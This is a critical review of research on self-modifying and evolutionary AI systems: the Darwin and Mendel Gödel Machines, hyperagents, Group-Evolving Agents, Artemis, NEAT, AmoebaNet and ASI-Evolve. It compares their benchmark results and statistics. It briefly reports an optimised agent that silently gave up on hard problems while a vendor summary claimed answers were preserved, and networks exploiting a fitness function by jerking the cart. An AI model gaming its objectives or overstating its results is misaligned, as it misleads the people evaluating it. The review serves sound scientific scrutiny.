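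In the robot test, the hyperagents nearly always wrote rewards that made the robot jump, while the hand-adapted DGM often wrote ones that only made it stand tall. The differences between the two methods weren't statistically significant on either task. But with five pairs of runs, the signed-rank test that Zhang and colleagues used can reach the usual 5% threshold only if it is one-sided and every pair favours the same method, so missing the threshold is only weak evidence against a real difference.

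The meta agents also built tools for their own work. One added a program that recorded scores across generations and calculated whether they were rising. Another kept notes on what had gone wrong. In one note, it recorded that a recent version was accepting 94% of papers because an earlier correction had gone too far, and the next version had stricter criteria for rejection.

### Can a better modifier work on a new task?

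Higher scores alone don't show that a meta agent has become better at making changes. Zhang and colleagues tested this ability directly by moving meta agents from the paper and robot tasks to the new task of grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They froze each meta agent, gave it 50 attempts to improve a task agent, and measured the gain in the test score.

The starting meta agent had a median gain of 0.0, while the evolved hyperagents gained 0.630. Moving only the evolved meta agent gave almost the same gain, 0.620, but moving only the evolved task agent gave 0.100. Agents from the hand-adapted DGM gained nothing.

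This result is the clearest evidence that self-modification can improve an agent's ability to modify agents. The experiment again starts from a score of zero caused by badly formatted answers, so the result partly measures whether the meta agent can fix the formatting. Still, the starting meta agent usually failed to fix it in 50 attempts.

The advantage shrank in a longer test that let the meta agents keep changing. After 200 iterations, runs that began with evolved hyperagents reached 0.640, compared with 0.610 for runs that began from scratch, and the confidence intervals overlapped heavily. Starting with evolved hyperagents sped up early progress, but the experiment doesn't show that it led to a better final agent.

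Hyperagents can also improve an existing human-designed grader. Starting from ProofAutoGrader, the search raised accuracy on the full set of problems from 56.1% to 60.1%. The average size of the grading errors barely changed, falling from 0.178 to 0.175.

### Do the gains compound?

Self-improvement would accelerate only if each generation became better at producing the next, by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding improvements. A rising benchmark score isn't enough to show this, because repeated search with a fixed modifier also raises scores. On SWE-bench, that kind of search achieved nearly two thirds of the DGM's gain.

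There is some evidence for the first part. The DGM beat the version with a fixed modifier, and 51.3% of its children could still edit code, compared with 32.5% for the fixed version. The mathematics test showed that an evolved meta agent could do better than the original on an unfamiliar task, but it compared only the beginning and end of the process. None of these papers reports the test needed to detect acceleration, in which researchers would freeze meta agents from several stages, give each the same starting task agent and budget, and see whether the improvement from one stage to the next was growing.

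Zhang and colleagues say in the hyperagents paper that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement. Wu, Xu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the whole field in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey that hasn't yet been peer-reviewed. They find that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further ones, but that no study has established reliable acceleration. They name the quality of feedback and the lack of independent validation among the main constraints.

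Feedback was a problem for much earlier systems too. Ren and colleagues describe EURISKO, Douglas Lenat's program from the early 1980s, which could rewrite its own problem-solving rules. Its success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the results and removed unproductive rules. Benchmarks now automate much of that work, but people still choose the tasks and write the tests.

The fixed parts of these systems also limit how far gains can build up. Hyperagents can rewrite their prompts, tools and meta agent, but the language model stays fixed, and in the main experiments the tasks and the rule for choosing parents were fixed too. In an early trial, Zhang and colleagues let the system edit that rule as well. According to The Decoder's *Meta's hyperagents improve at tasks and improve at improving*, the rules it found did better than choosing parents at random but worse than the hand-designed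 rule.

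## Recombining agents: Artemis and the Mendel Gödel Machine

In the DGM and the HGM, every child descends from one parent. If one lineage develops a better editing tool and another learns to check its repairs, neither gets the other's improvement unless it rediscovers it. Crossover could put both in one agent. But the parts of a program depend on one another. A tool copied from one agent may call functions that exist only in that agent's code, so improvements that work in the parents may fail when combined in a child.

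### Ten changes in two parents

Suppose an agent needs ten changes to reach its best form, and each change helps regardless of the others. One parent has changes 1 to 5 and the other has changes 6 to 10. With mutation alone, one of them would have to discover five more changes, although the population already contains all ten.

Uniform crossover takes each of the ten items from either parent at random. The child gets all ten changes with probability (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024. On average it gets five, as many as each parent has, and it gets more than five about 38% of the time.

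One-point crossover copies one parent up to a cut and the other parent after it. If the child takes its beginning from the first parent, a cut after change 5 gives it all ten changes, and each of the other eight possible cuts gives it between six and nine. A single cut can combine all ten because each parent's changes are next to each other. If one parent had the odd-numbered changes and the other the even-numbered ones, no single cut could give a child more than six.

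An editor that understood both parents could choose the right five changes from each, wherever they were. It could also rewrite them to fit together, which neither kind of random crossover can do.

### The headless chicken test

According to the building-block hypothesis, which grew out of John Holland's work on genetic algorithms, good solutions contain small groups of parts that work well together. Selection spreads these groups through the population, and crossover assembles them into larger ones.

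Crossover can improve a search even if it doesn't pass useful information between members of the population, because replacing half of a program is also a very large mutation. In *Crossover, Macromutation, and Population-based Search* (1995), Terry Jones proposed a test to distinguish the two effects. It replaces normal crossover with "headless chicken crossover", which combines each parent with a newly generated random individual that carries no information from the search. If the search does just as well, normal crossover wasn't passing useful information between members, and a simpler method with no population might work as well.

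In *Subtree Crossover* (1997), Angeline applied the test to genetic programming, where crossover swaps randomly chosen branches between programs written as trees. Two versions of headless chicken crossover performed as well as ordinary crossover or better. Angeline took this as evidence that the building-block hypothesis doesn't describe how these searches work.

Crossover sometimes passes the test. *Evolving A-Type Artificial Neural Networks* (2011) tried a crossover operator on a simple kind of network that Alan Turing had described, and the operator beat the headless chicken version on both comparison tasks. Disruption isn't always harmful either. Eshelman argued that in a genetic algorithm that also keeps its best individuals, certain highly disruptive crossover operators make the search more effective. So the value of crossover depends on the problem, how the search represents solutions,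 and how it handles offspring that perform badly.

### When a language model does the combining

Language models can combine two programs without cutting them at random places. *Language Model Crossover* (2023) describes a method that lists several parents in a prompt and treats the model's continuation as their offspring. The method relies on large models' ability to pick up a pattern from a few examples, and it works on sentences and equations as well as code.

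Other systems tell the model what to do with the parents. *AutoICE* (2025), which evolves C programs, picks pairs from the fittest individuals so that code with syntax errors is less likely to spread. The model treats one parent as the base and improves it with ideas from the other. *EvoMaestro* (2026) defines crossover similarly, with the model reading two or more parents, combining their ideas and writing the result as a set of code edits.

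This should produce fewer broken children, but it makes Jones's question harder to answer. A model that reads two programs may take something useful from the second, but it may also write an improvement that it would have found from the first alone, or one suggested by the extra logs and test results that came with the second. A fair test therefore has to control for both how much the model reads and where the second program comes from.

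### Artemis

Brookes, Voskanyan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Excellence*, applied crossover to the settings of existing agents. Their platform, Artemis, is a commercial product of TurinTech AI, where most of them work.

Artemis treats an agent's configuration as its genome, with four kinds of gene:

- prompts
- tool descriptions, including error messages and instructions for use
- the choice of which model does which job
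- numerical settings, such as time limits and temperature, which controls how random a model's output is

A user gives Artemis the code, a benchmark and a goal in plain English, and Artemis finds the parts of the code to change. Several language models then mutate each part or cross over different versions of it. Brookes and colleagues describe this crossover only in general terms, as merging successful elements from different candidates. Quick checks, such as scoring by a language model, remove weak versions before they reach the slower benchmark.

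This genetic search evolves each component separately. To find a prompt and a tool description that work well together, Artemis uses Bayesian optimisation, which predicts promising combinations from the results of earlier ones. This is the step most like taking parts from two agents, but it does not use crossover.

Brookes and colleagues tested Artemis on four agents. The ALE agent solves programming-contest problems, Mini-SWE makes Python code faster, CrewAI solves difficult mathematics problems, and MathTales solves primary-school mathematics problems with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. In the table, p is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the change had no real effect.

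| Agent | Measure | Before | After | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE, new prompts | problems solved | 66.0% | 75.0% | 0.10 |
| ALE, new search strategy | problems solved | 66.0% | 72.2% | 0.10 |
| Mini-SWE | performance score | 0.891 | 0.981 | below 0.005 |
| CrewAI | accuracy | 82% | 76% | 0.027 |
| CrewAI | tokens per problem | 12,033 | 7,330 | below 0.000001 |
| MathTales | accuracy | 59% | 81% | below 0.001 |

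The paper's headline figures are relative changes, so the 13.6% improvement for ALE is a gain of nine percentage points. The two ALE searches took 672 hours, but neither result was statistically significant. Brookes and colleagues list no separate test problems for this agent, so the score may come from the same 40 problems that guided the search.

Mini-SWE improved on average, but the change varied widely between projects. Its score rose from 36.1% to 43.3% on the requests library and fell by 0.1 points on pylint.

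Artemis made the CrewAI agent cheaper to run but less accurate. It set token limits, so the agent now gives up on the problems that need the most tokens. In a second evaluation, with fewer but larger samples, accuracy was 78%, the saving was 36.9%, and the loss of accuracy wasn't significant. TurinTech AI's web summary, *Evolving Excellence* (2025), claims a saving of about 37% "with answers preserved". That is too generous, since accuracy fell in both evaluations, and significantly in the main one.

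MathTales provides the best evidence of improvement. Artemis chose its configuration on 50 problems, and the researchers then tested that configuration three times on a set of 300. The original agent often got stuck in a loop and finished 79.6% of the problems, compared with 91.7% for the new configuration. Accuracy on the finished problems also rose, from about 74% to 88%, so the higher completion rate explains only part of the gain.

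These results don't show that crossover helped, because Brookes and colleagues report no run without it. Some of the searches were also tiny. MathTales had two generations of three variants and Mini-SWE had three generations of three, so a language model asked to rewrite the prompt a few times might have done just as well. Several of the original prompts were also very vague. ALE's original prompt contained the instruction to "consider edge cases", and the new one listed which cases to check. Outsiders can't easily test whether crossover helped, because the company plans to release the agents' code but not the full platform.

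### Three ways to learn from past attempts

The *Mendel Gödel Machine* (MGM), published in August 2026, builds on the HGM. It keeps the HGM's archive and its lineage-based rule for choosing what to expand, but changes what an agent sees when it edits its own code. There are three operators:

- **Clonal mutation** shows the agent one of its own failed attempts, as the HGM does.
- **Reaction-norm mutation** shows it two of its own attempts at different tasks, at least one of them a failure. In biology, a reaction norm is the pattern of how one genotype turns out in different environments.
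- **Cross-lineage hybridization** shows it two attempts at the same task, its own failed one and one by an agent from another lineage.

When all three are available, the MGM uses clonal mutation 10% of the time and each of the others 45% of the time. The comparisons need no extra testing because the attempts come from tests the search has already run.

Suppose an agent fails a JavaScript task because it renamed a function that the tests expected. From this attempt alone, the agent might conclude that it needs better instructions for JavaScript. If it also fails a Go task by renaming a function, the more likely problem is that it doesn't treat required names as fixed.

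In hybridization, the failing agent studies the other agent's approach to the task, works out what that agent did differently and writes its own version of the useful behaviour without copying any code. The child inherits all its existing code from the failing agent and belongs to that agent's lineage. If both agents failed, the MGM edits the one with the better record and uses the other's attempt for contrast.

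In one run on Polyglot, an agent had learned to treat tests as strict contracts, matching the exact function names, expected values and error messages. It passed a JavaScript task about chess queens that an agent in another lineage had failed. After comparing the two attempts, the failing agent produced a child that also passed. A behaviour can therefore move between lineages, but we can't tell from one example how often it does.

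Hybridization needs tasks that two agents from different lineages have both attempted. The MGM has a setting that can make tasks with past failures more likely to be selected again, which should create more of these overlaps. In all the experiments this setting was 1, which under the published formula gives such tasks no preference.

### Why a comparison might narrow the search

The MGM's developers explain the expected benefit with an additive model. It represents an agent as 100 parts, each either right or wrong, and measures progress by the number of wrong parts. Each task depends on five parts, and the agent solves it only if all five are right. An agent with d wrong parts therefore solves a task with probability

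((100 − d)/100)^5

With 20 wrong parts, this is about 33%.

One failure shows that at least one of the five parts is wrong, but not which. If only one is wrong and the agent picks at random which part to change, it picks the faulty one 20% of the time. Its chance of repairing the fault is then s/5, where s is the chance that an edit to the faulty part works.

Now suppose the same wrong part caused two failures. It must be one of the parts that both tasks need. Apart from the shared fault, each task needs four other parts, so the expected number of parts in common is

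1 + (5 − 1)²/(100 − 1) ≈ 1.16

The agent therefore picks the wrong part at least 86% of the time.

Hybridization narrows the list of possible faults in a different way. If another agent solved the task, all five of its parts must be right. If the failed agent has three of the same parts, its fault must be in one of the other two, which leaves a 50% chance of guessing the faulty one.

These results depend on the evidence being as helpful as it is in the model. Two failures may have different causes. In the model, if an agent has 20 wrong parts, two failed tasks chosen at random share a wrong part only about 11% of the time. Real agents have some parts that nearly every task uses, such as the file editor, so their failures probably share a cause more often. A real agent also has to infer the differences from long logs, whereas in the model it can cross parts off a list.

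The developers' simulations don't test this assumption, because they set the chance of a successful repair after a comparison to 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2 times the chance after a single failure. The simulated MGM beat the HGM whenever this ratio was above 1, and behaved much like it when the ratio was 1. This confirms that better repairs speed up the search, but testing whether comparisons lead to better repairs requires experiments on real agents.

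### The Mendel Gödel Machine against the HGM

In the main experiments, both methods used the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and started from the same agent. Each search ran 200 evaluations, with one agent attempting one task in each, and made 24 self-modifications. The developers then froze the best agents and tested them on other benchmarks and with other models:

| Evolved on | Tested on | Starting agent | HGM | MGM |
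|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified-60 | same tasks | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| Polyglot-60 | same tasks | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |
| Polyglot-60 | SWE-bench Pro, 60 tasks | 16.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| Polyglot-60 | SWE-bench Multilingual, 60 tasks | 41.7% | 43.3% | 55.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified-60 | same tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 50.0% | 60.0% | 66.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified-60 | same tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.0% | 70.0% | 75.0% |

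The MGM leads by three tasks on SWE-bench Verified and by about nine on Polyglot. The Polyglot lead is much harder to attribute to luck in the final test. The two methods took similar amounts of time, and their edits used similar numbers of tokens.

The Polyglot agent also solved 210 of the 225 tasks in the full benchmark, or 93.3%. Most of those tasks played no part in the search, so the score on the smaller set wasn't inflated by selection. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the same agent reached 96.9% on the full benchmark, but without a reported score for the starting agent with that model, we can't tell how much evolution contributed.

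The transfer to SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual is encouraging because the tasks were new and the HGM's agent hardly improved on them. But all the results in the table come from only two searches per method. If the MGM's Polyglot search found an unusually good agent by chance, that agent would do well on all three benchmarks.

A further pair of searches used Qwen3-Coder-Next, a larger model specialised in coding, and did worse than those with the smaller Qwen model. The HGM raised its SWE-bench score from 33.3% to 40.0%, and the MGM raised it to 41.7%, a lead of one task. The developers suggest that finding the cause of a failure takes general reasoning, which the smaller model does better. Their discussion of this result gives the MGM's score with the smaller model as 61.7%, but their tables give 78.3%, and they don't explain the difference.

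To see what each operator contributed, the developers ran the Polyglot search again without one of them:

| Version | Polyglot-60 |
|---|---|
| Full MGM | 93.2% |
| Without reaction-norm mutation | 79.7% |
| Without hybridization | 74.6% |
| HGM (clonal mutation only) | 77.9% |

Removing hybridization lowered the score by 18.6 points. The version without it still had reaction-norm mutation, yet it scored below the HGM, which had neither of the new operators. Under the additive model, it should have scored higher than the HGM. Either reaction-norm mutation is of little use without hybridization, or the results vary a lot from one search to the next.

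The second explanation is plausible, because each search chose its final agent after few tests. The version without hybridization chose an agent that had passed 88% of its 16 tests but then scored 74.6% on the whole set. With 16 tests, the standard error is about 11 points, so the search could easily have missed a better agent. The developers say that cost limited the number of independent runs, and they don't report how much results varied across repeated searches. The 18.6-point drop is therefore some evidence that hybridization helps, but not a reliable measure of how much.

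### Group-Evolving Agents

*Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026), published six months before the MGM, describes a system in which agents also learn from other lineages. In each round, two parents produce two children. Each parent contributes the changes made to its code so far, its attempt at a task it failed, the log of that attempt and the result. Each parent then reads both sets of material and edits its own code.

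This is closer to crossover than the MGM's hybridization is, because an agent sees the other's code changes and could copy them. But the comparison between attempts is less controlled. Each parent contributes its own failed attempt, usually on a different task, so differences between the attempts may come from the tasks rather than the agents.

The rule for choosing parents multiplies an agent's score by the square root of its novelty. Novelty measures how much the set of tasks an agent solves differs from the sets solved by the four most similar agents in the archive. An agent that scores 60% with a novelty of 0.04 gets 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. One that scores 50% with a novelty of 0.09 gets 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, so it ranks higher despite solving fewer tasks.

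Weng and colleagues compared their system, Group-Evolving Agents, with their own version of the DGM. On SWE-bench Verified, both systems used the same models, produced 60 agents and cost about $13,000 each to run. Group-Evolving Agents reached 71.0% and the DGM 56.7%. On Polyglot, the scores were 88.3% and 68.3%.

The two agents' SWE-bench scores may come from different sets of tasks, which would make the 14-point gap between them hard to interpret. The benchmark has 500 tasks, and no whole number of tasks out of 500 gives a score of 56.7%, but 34 out of 60 does after rounding. The 71.0% score is possible with 500 tasks but not with 60.

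The features of the best agents are more informative. Weng and colleagues identified nine important tools and features that appeared during the searches. Their best agent had eight of them, and five of those had come from different parents. The best DGM agent had five. The other four had appeared in other DGM lineages, but the DGM had no way to transfer features between lineages. Weng and colleagues also point out that their best agent drew on 17 earlier agents and the DGM's on nine, but this difference is less informative, because an agent that reads two parents' records in every round will have more ancestors.

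In another test, the researchers put bugs into agents' code. An agent paired with a healthy partner repaired itself in 1.4 rounds on average over five trials, while one working alone needed five. The partner came from the same parent group, so the faulty agent could see from its records how a working version behaved. Sharing helped here, though repairing known damage is easier than finding a new improvement.

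### Recombination or more evidence?

None of these studies separates the benefit of combining lineages from the benefit of seeing more evidence. In Group-Evolving Agents, each agent reads two sets of records, while each of the DGM's agents reads one, and the two systems also choose parents by different rules. Weng and colleagues didn't test a version in which an agent reads two sets of its own records.

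The MGM experiments come closest to testing whether learning from other lineages helps, because reaction-norm mutation and hybridization both show the agent two attempts. The main difference is whether the second attempt comes from the same agent or, as in hybridization, from another lineage. MGM scored 79.7% with only hybridization and clonal mutation, and 74.6% with only reaction-norm and clonal mutation. This favours learning from other lineages, but the gap is only about three tasks and each version was run only once. Hybridization also compares attempts at the same task, while reaction-norm mutation compares attempts at different tasks.

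A cleaner experiment would always show the agent two attempts at the same task and change only who made the second one. The second attempt could come from the same agent, an agent from a different lineage, or an unrelated agent from outside the search, which would be a version of the headless chicken test. If the unrelated agent helped just as much, the benefit would come from having a comparison, and the population would add nothing. A fourth version could let the agent copy the other agent's code, to test whether true crossover adds anything to studying its behaviour. Each version would need several full searches. At the prices Weng and colleagues paid for SWE-bench, five searches for each of the four versions would cost about $260,000.

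## Evolving network structure: NEAT, AmoebaNet and ASI-Evolve

The coding agents in the last two sections rewrote their own code, but the language model inside them stayed fixed. Evolution can also change a neural network itself. NEAT, from 2002, evolved the structure and weights of very small networks together. AmoebaNet, from 2018, evolved the structure of image classifiers and trained their weights with gradient descent. Newer methods surpassed the results of both long ago. In ASI-Evolve, from 2026, language models write new network structures as code, and also design training data and learning algorithms.

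### Why two networks are hard to cross

The same neural network can be written down in many ways, which makes crossover difficult. Suppose a network has three hidden units, A, B and C. Their order doesn't affect what the network computes, so another network may have the same units in the order C, B, A. If a child takes its first unit from the second network and the other two from the first, it gets C, B, C and lacks A, although both parents had all three units.

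Researchers call this the competing conventions problem. Three hidden units have six possible orders, and ten have about 3.6 million. The problem is worse when the parents have different structures, because one may have units with no counterpart in the other. Some earlier researchers gave up on crossover for this reason and used only mutation.

### Historical markings

*Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies* (Stanley and Miikkulainen, 2002) introduced NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), which solved the alignment problem by recording where each connection came from. A NEAT genome is a list of connections. Each entry contains the two units the connection joins, its weight, whether it is enabled, and an innovation number. Each new connection gets the next unused number, and descendants that inherit the connection keep its number.

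NEAT adds structure through two kinds of mutation. One adds a connection between two existing units. The other places a new unit in the middle of an existing connection. This second mutation switches off the old connection, gives the connection into the new unit a weight of 1, and gives the connection out of it the old connection's weight, so the network's behaviour changes only slightly at first.

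Suppose that units 1, 2 and 3 are inputs, unit 4 is the output and unit 5 is hidden. Parents P and Q descend from a network that gained unit 5 by splitting the connection from 2 to 4. P later gained a connection from 1 to 5, and Q gained one from 3 to 5. The table lines up their weights by innovation number:

| Number | Connection | P | Q | Child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 → 4 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
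| 2 | 2 → 4 | −0.4 (off) | −0.4 (off) | −0.4 (off) |
| 3 | 3 → 4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 2 → 5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 5 → 4 | −0.2 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| 6 | 1 → 5 | 0.6 | | 0.6 |
| 7 | 3 → 5 | | 0.8 | |

Both parents have connections 1 to 5, so the child takes each of those from either parent at random. Connections 6 and 7 each exist in only one parent, and the child inherits such connections from the fitter parent, here P. If the parents were equally fit, it would inherit these at random too. Matching connections by their position in the two lists would have paired P's sixth connection with Q's sixth, although they join different units.

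Two connections with the same number have a common origin, but their weights may have changed so much that they now do different jobs. NEAT recognises a repeated mutation only within one generation. If the connection from 1 to 5 appeared again in another lineage in a later generation, it would get a new number and NEAT wouldn't align the two.

### Protecting new structures

A new unit or connection usually lowers a network's fitness at first, because its weights haven't had time to adapt. If it had to compete with the whole population straight away, it would probably disappear within a generation, even if it was essential to a good solution. NEAT therefore divides the population into species, and networks compete mainly within their own species. It uses innovation numbers again to calculate the distance between two genomes:

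δ = c1·E/N + c2·D/N + c3·W

E is the number of excess connections, which are unmatched connections numbered higher than any in the other genome. D is the number of disjoint connections, which are unmatched but numbered within the other genome's range. W is the average difference between the weights of matching connections, and N is the number of connections in the larger genome. N can be set to 1 when both genomes have fewer than 20 connections.

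In most of the experiments, c1 and c2 were 1, c3 was 0.4, and two genomes were compatible if their distance was no more than 3. In the table, connection 6 is disjoint and 7 is excess. The average weight difference is 0.3, so the distance is 1 + 1 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 2.12, and P and Q can belong to the same species. If Q then splits one of its connections, it gains two more excess connections. The distance rises to 4.12, so Q would no longer fit in a species represented by P.

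NEAT divides each network's fitness by the size of its species, then allocates offspring to each species in proportion to the sum of these adjusted values, which equals the species' average fitness. Suppose a population of 150 contains one species of 140 networks with an average fitness of 10 and a new species of ten with an average of 8. The new species gets 8/18 of the next generation, or about 67 places, despite being smaller and less fit. This gives new species strong but temporary protection, since a species that goes 15 generations without improving can't reproduce.

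NEAT also starts with no hidden units and adds structure only by mutation. Small networks have fewer weights to search, and added structure survives only if it proves useful.

### Pole balancing and the ablations

Stanley and Miikkulainen tested NEAT on a simulated cart that carries two hinged poles, one a metre long and the other ten centimetres. The network pushes the cart along a 4.8-metre track and must keep both poles up for 100,000 steps, about 30 minutes of simulated time. In a harder version, the network doesn't receive the speeds of the cart and poles, so it needs looped connections to work them out from earlier positions. That version's fitness function penalised wobbling because networks could otherwise keep the poles up by jerking the cart back and forth.

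The table shows the average number of networks each method evaluated before it found a solution. The figures for the other methods come from earlier papers.

| Method | With speeds | Without speeds |
|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary programming | 307,200 | |
| Conventional neuroevolution | 80,000 | |
| SANE | 12,600 | |
| ESP | 3,800 | 169,466 |
| Cellular Encoding | | 840,000 |
| NEAT | 3,600 | 33,184 |

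ESP evolves the weights of a fixed structure, and restarts with a different number of hidden units when it gets stuck. On the easier task it was about as fast as NEAT, though NEAT's solutions had at most four hidden units and ESP's had ten. On the harder task NEAT was five times faster. ESP restarted about four times for each solution it found, and Stanley and Miikkulainen say the two methods were about equally fast excluding restarts. NEAT was therefore faster because it rarely got stuck, which they attribute to its use of species to search several structures at once.

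They then removed parts of NEAT and repeated the easier task:

| Version | Evaluations | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed structure with ten hidden units | 30,239 | 80% |
| Random starting structures, no species | 25,600 | 25% |
| Random starting structures | 23,033 | 5% |
| No crossover | 5,557 | 0% |
| Full NEAT | 3,600 | 0% |

The averages leave out failed runs, so they understate how much removing growth hurts the search. The version without species was seven times slower than full NEAT, but this overstates the benefit of species because that version also started from random structures, which alone accounts for most of the slowdown. When both versions started from random structures, removing species increased the average by only 11%, while failures rose from one run in 20 to five in 20. Stanley and Miikkulainen didn't test a version that started small and had no species, because they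 expected no new structure to survive in it.

Without crossover, NEAT needed 54% more evaluations. The experiment ran each version 120 times, so it is much firmer evidence for crossover than the agent studies in the previous section, which each relied on a single search. But it tested crossover by removing it, which is a weaker check than the headless chicken test.

### AmoebaNet and ageing evolution

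An image classifier has millions of weights, compared with a handful in NEAT's networks, and gradient descent sets that many far more efficiently than evolution. *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2018) therefore used evolution only for the structure. Each candidate was a stack of repeated modules called cells. One cell design preserved the size of the image, and the other reduced it. A cell had five steps. Each step took two earlier outputs, applied an operation such as a convolution to each, and added the results. A mutation changed one input or one operation, except 5% of the time, when it changed nothing.

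The search worked as follows:

1. Train 100 random architectures and measure their accuracy on images kept out of training.
2. Draw 25 members of the population at random.
3. Copy the architecture of the most accurate one and mutate it.
4. Train the child from scratch by gradient descent and add it to the population.
5. Discard the oldest member, however accurate it is.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the search has trained 20,000 models.

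Step 5 was new. The usual version of this method discards the worst model in the sample, so a high-scoring one can survive indefinitely. But training is partly random, so some models score well by luck.

Suppose a model gets a lucky score that no other model ever beats. It appears in a sample of 25 about 22% of the time, and it becomes the parent whenever it does. With ageing, it is removed after 100 rounds, when it has had about 22 children. Without ageing, it could stay for all 19,900 rounds and have about 4,400 children, so more than a fifth of the search would go into variations of one lucky model.

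Ageing also retests good architectures, because an architecture can outlast its original model only through a child that the program trains from scratch. About one child in 20 is an exact copy of its parent, and the others differ by one change. If the parent scored well by luck, its children will usually score lower and the line will die out.

Real and colleagues present this explanation as a conjecture. In small experiments with low-resolution models, ageing beat the usual method for most population and sample sizes. It also beat that method on an artificial problem whose only difficulty was noisy scores. But ageing doesn't protect the final choice from noise, because the algorithm returns the most accurate model from the entire search. The researchers therefore took the 20 best models from each search, enlarged them and trained them again for longer.

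"Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search" compared evolution with reinforcement learning and random search, running each five times on CIFAR-10, a set of small images. In the reinforcement learning version, a second neural network proposed architectures and learned from their accuracy. Each run trained 20,000 models on 450 graphics processors for about seven days, or roughly 75,000 processor-hours. Evolution reached half of the maximum accuracy in about half the time reinforcement learning took, but the two finished about equally accurate, and both beat random search. The evolved models also needed less computation than those found by reinforcement learning.

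The researchers then trained the best evolved architecture, AmoebaNet-A, on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs with 1,000 categories. These are the results alongside the best hand-designed network in their comparison and two found by other automated methods:

| Network | Parameters | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-Path-Net-131 (designed by hand) | 79.5 million | 81.5% |
| NASNet-A | 88.9 million | 82.7% |
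| PNASNet-5 | 86.1 million | 82.9% |
| AmoebaNet-A | 86.7 million | 82.8% |
| AmoebaNet-A, enlarged | 469 million | 83.9% |

AmoebaNet-A was the first evolved classifier to beat hand-designed ones on ImageNet, and its 83.9% accuracy was a record at the time. But at a similar size it did no better than the other automated designs, and it set the record only after being made more than five times larger. People had also designed the cells and the list of operations, so evolution was choosing among combinations of parts already known to work.

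### Random search as a baseline

In a well-designed search space, even random search can find good networks. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, tested random search with early stopping, which saves computation by abandoning weak candidates partway through training. It did at least as well as ENAS, a leading architecture search method, on CIFAR-10 and on PTB, a standard language-modelling task. ENAS didn't use evolution, so this result doesn't contradict AmoebaNet's win over random search, but it means a good final network is weak evidence for the search method that found it.

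ENAS was part of a move to methods that use less computation by sharing weights. These methods train one large network that contains every candidate as a subnetwork. To score a candidate, the program runs only that subnetwork with the shared weights, so it doesn't have to train thousands of individual networks. But a candidate may score differently with shared weights than it would if trained separately.

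Li and Talwalkar found that random search worked better with weight sharing than with early stopping. On PTB, their result was the best from any architecture search at the time. They also described problems reproducing published results in the field, and released their own code and random seeds.

### Architectures written by language models

In the newer searches, a language model can propose any network structure it can write as code. A group mainly from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Generative AI Research Lab applied this approach to linear attention. Attention in a standard language model compares every token with every earlier one, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention instead keeps a compressed memory of the earlier tokens, so the computation grows in proportion to the length.

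The group first published the search in July 2025 as *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, which compared its results to Move 37, a famous surprise move by the Go program AlphaGo. The revised version, *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), has a more modest title and counts 105 successful designs instead of 106. *ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026) reports the same table of results as part of a broader system. The two papers seem to describe the same experiment, so their matching results aren't independent confirmation.

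ASI-Evolve's loop has four stages:

1. **Learn.** The system picks a parent from its ten best designs and other examples from its best 50. It also retrieves relevant notes from a knowledge base of about 150 entries, which the group drew from 100 research papers.
2. **Design.** A language model writes a new architecture and the reasoning behind it. Other checks reject near-duplicates and code that would let the network see future tokens.
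3. **Experiment.** The system trains and tests the network. If the code fails, a debugging agent tries to repair it.
4. **Analyse.** A language model turns the logs and scores into a short report for use in later rounds.

A design's fitness was the average of three numbers: its improvement in training loss, its improvement on benchmarks, and a language model's rating of qualities such as novelty and elegance. The formula compressed large improvements, so after about 900 rounds the rating had more influence on which designs became parents. The group intended this to encourage variety, but it also meant that later rounds partly selected for designs the language model rated highly, much as in Co-Scientist's tournament.

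### How many designs passed

The search ran 1,773 experiments with networks of about 20 million parameters and compared them with DeltaNet, a human-designed form of linear attention. According to the 2025 paper, 1,350 passed the first filter. The group tested about 150 of these at 340 million parameters, and 105 beat DeltaNet. It then chose five for a final test at 1.3 billion parameters. The project took about 20,000 processor-hours.

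The final test averaged accuracy over 14 benchmarks. Eight had also guided the search, and six were new:

| Architecture | Eight search benchmarks | Six new benchmarks | All 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 55.76 | 44.74 | 51.04 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 55.09 | 44.28 | 50.46 |
| Mamba2 | 56.47 | 44.61 | 51.38 |
| Best evolved design overall | 57.28 | 44.99 | 52.01 |
| Best evolved design on new benchmarks | 56.59 | 45.40 | 51.79 |

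The best evolved design gained 0.97 points over DeltaNet, compared with 0.34 for Mamba2, a leading human design. The claim that the system achieved nearly three times the human improvement comes from this comparison. However, the evolved design gained 1.52 points on the benchmarks used in the search and only 0.25 on the new ones. Nearly a third of its overall gain came from one benchmark, WinoGrande. The results include only one score per network, so we can't tell how much a second training run would change them.

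The new designs may also have used more computation than DeltaNet. The system stopped a training run for slowness only if it took more than twice as long as the baseline, and the group acknowledges that its designs may be slower than well-optimised human ones. The amount of training is also unclear, because the 2025 paper gives 15 billion tokens for the final test and the 2026 paper gives 100 billion.

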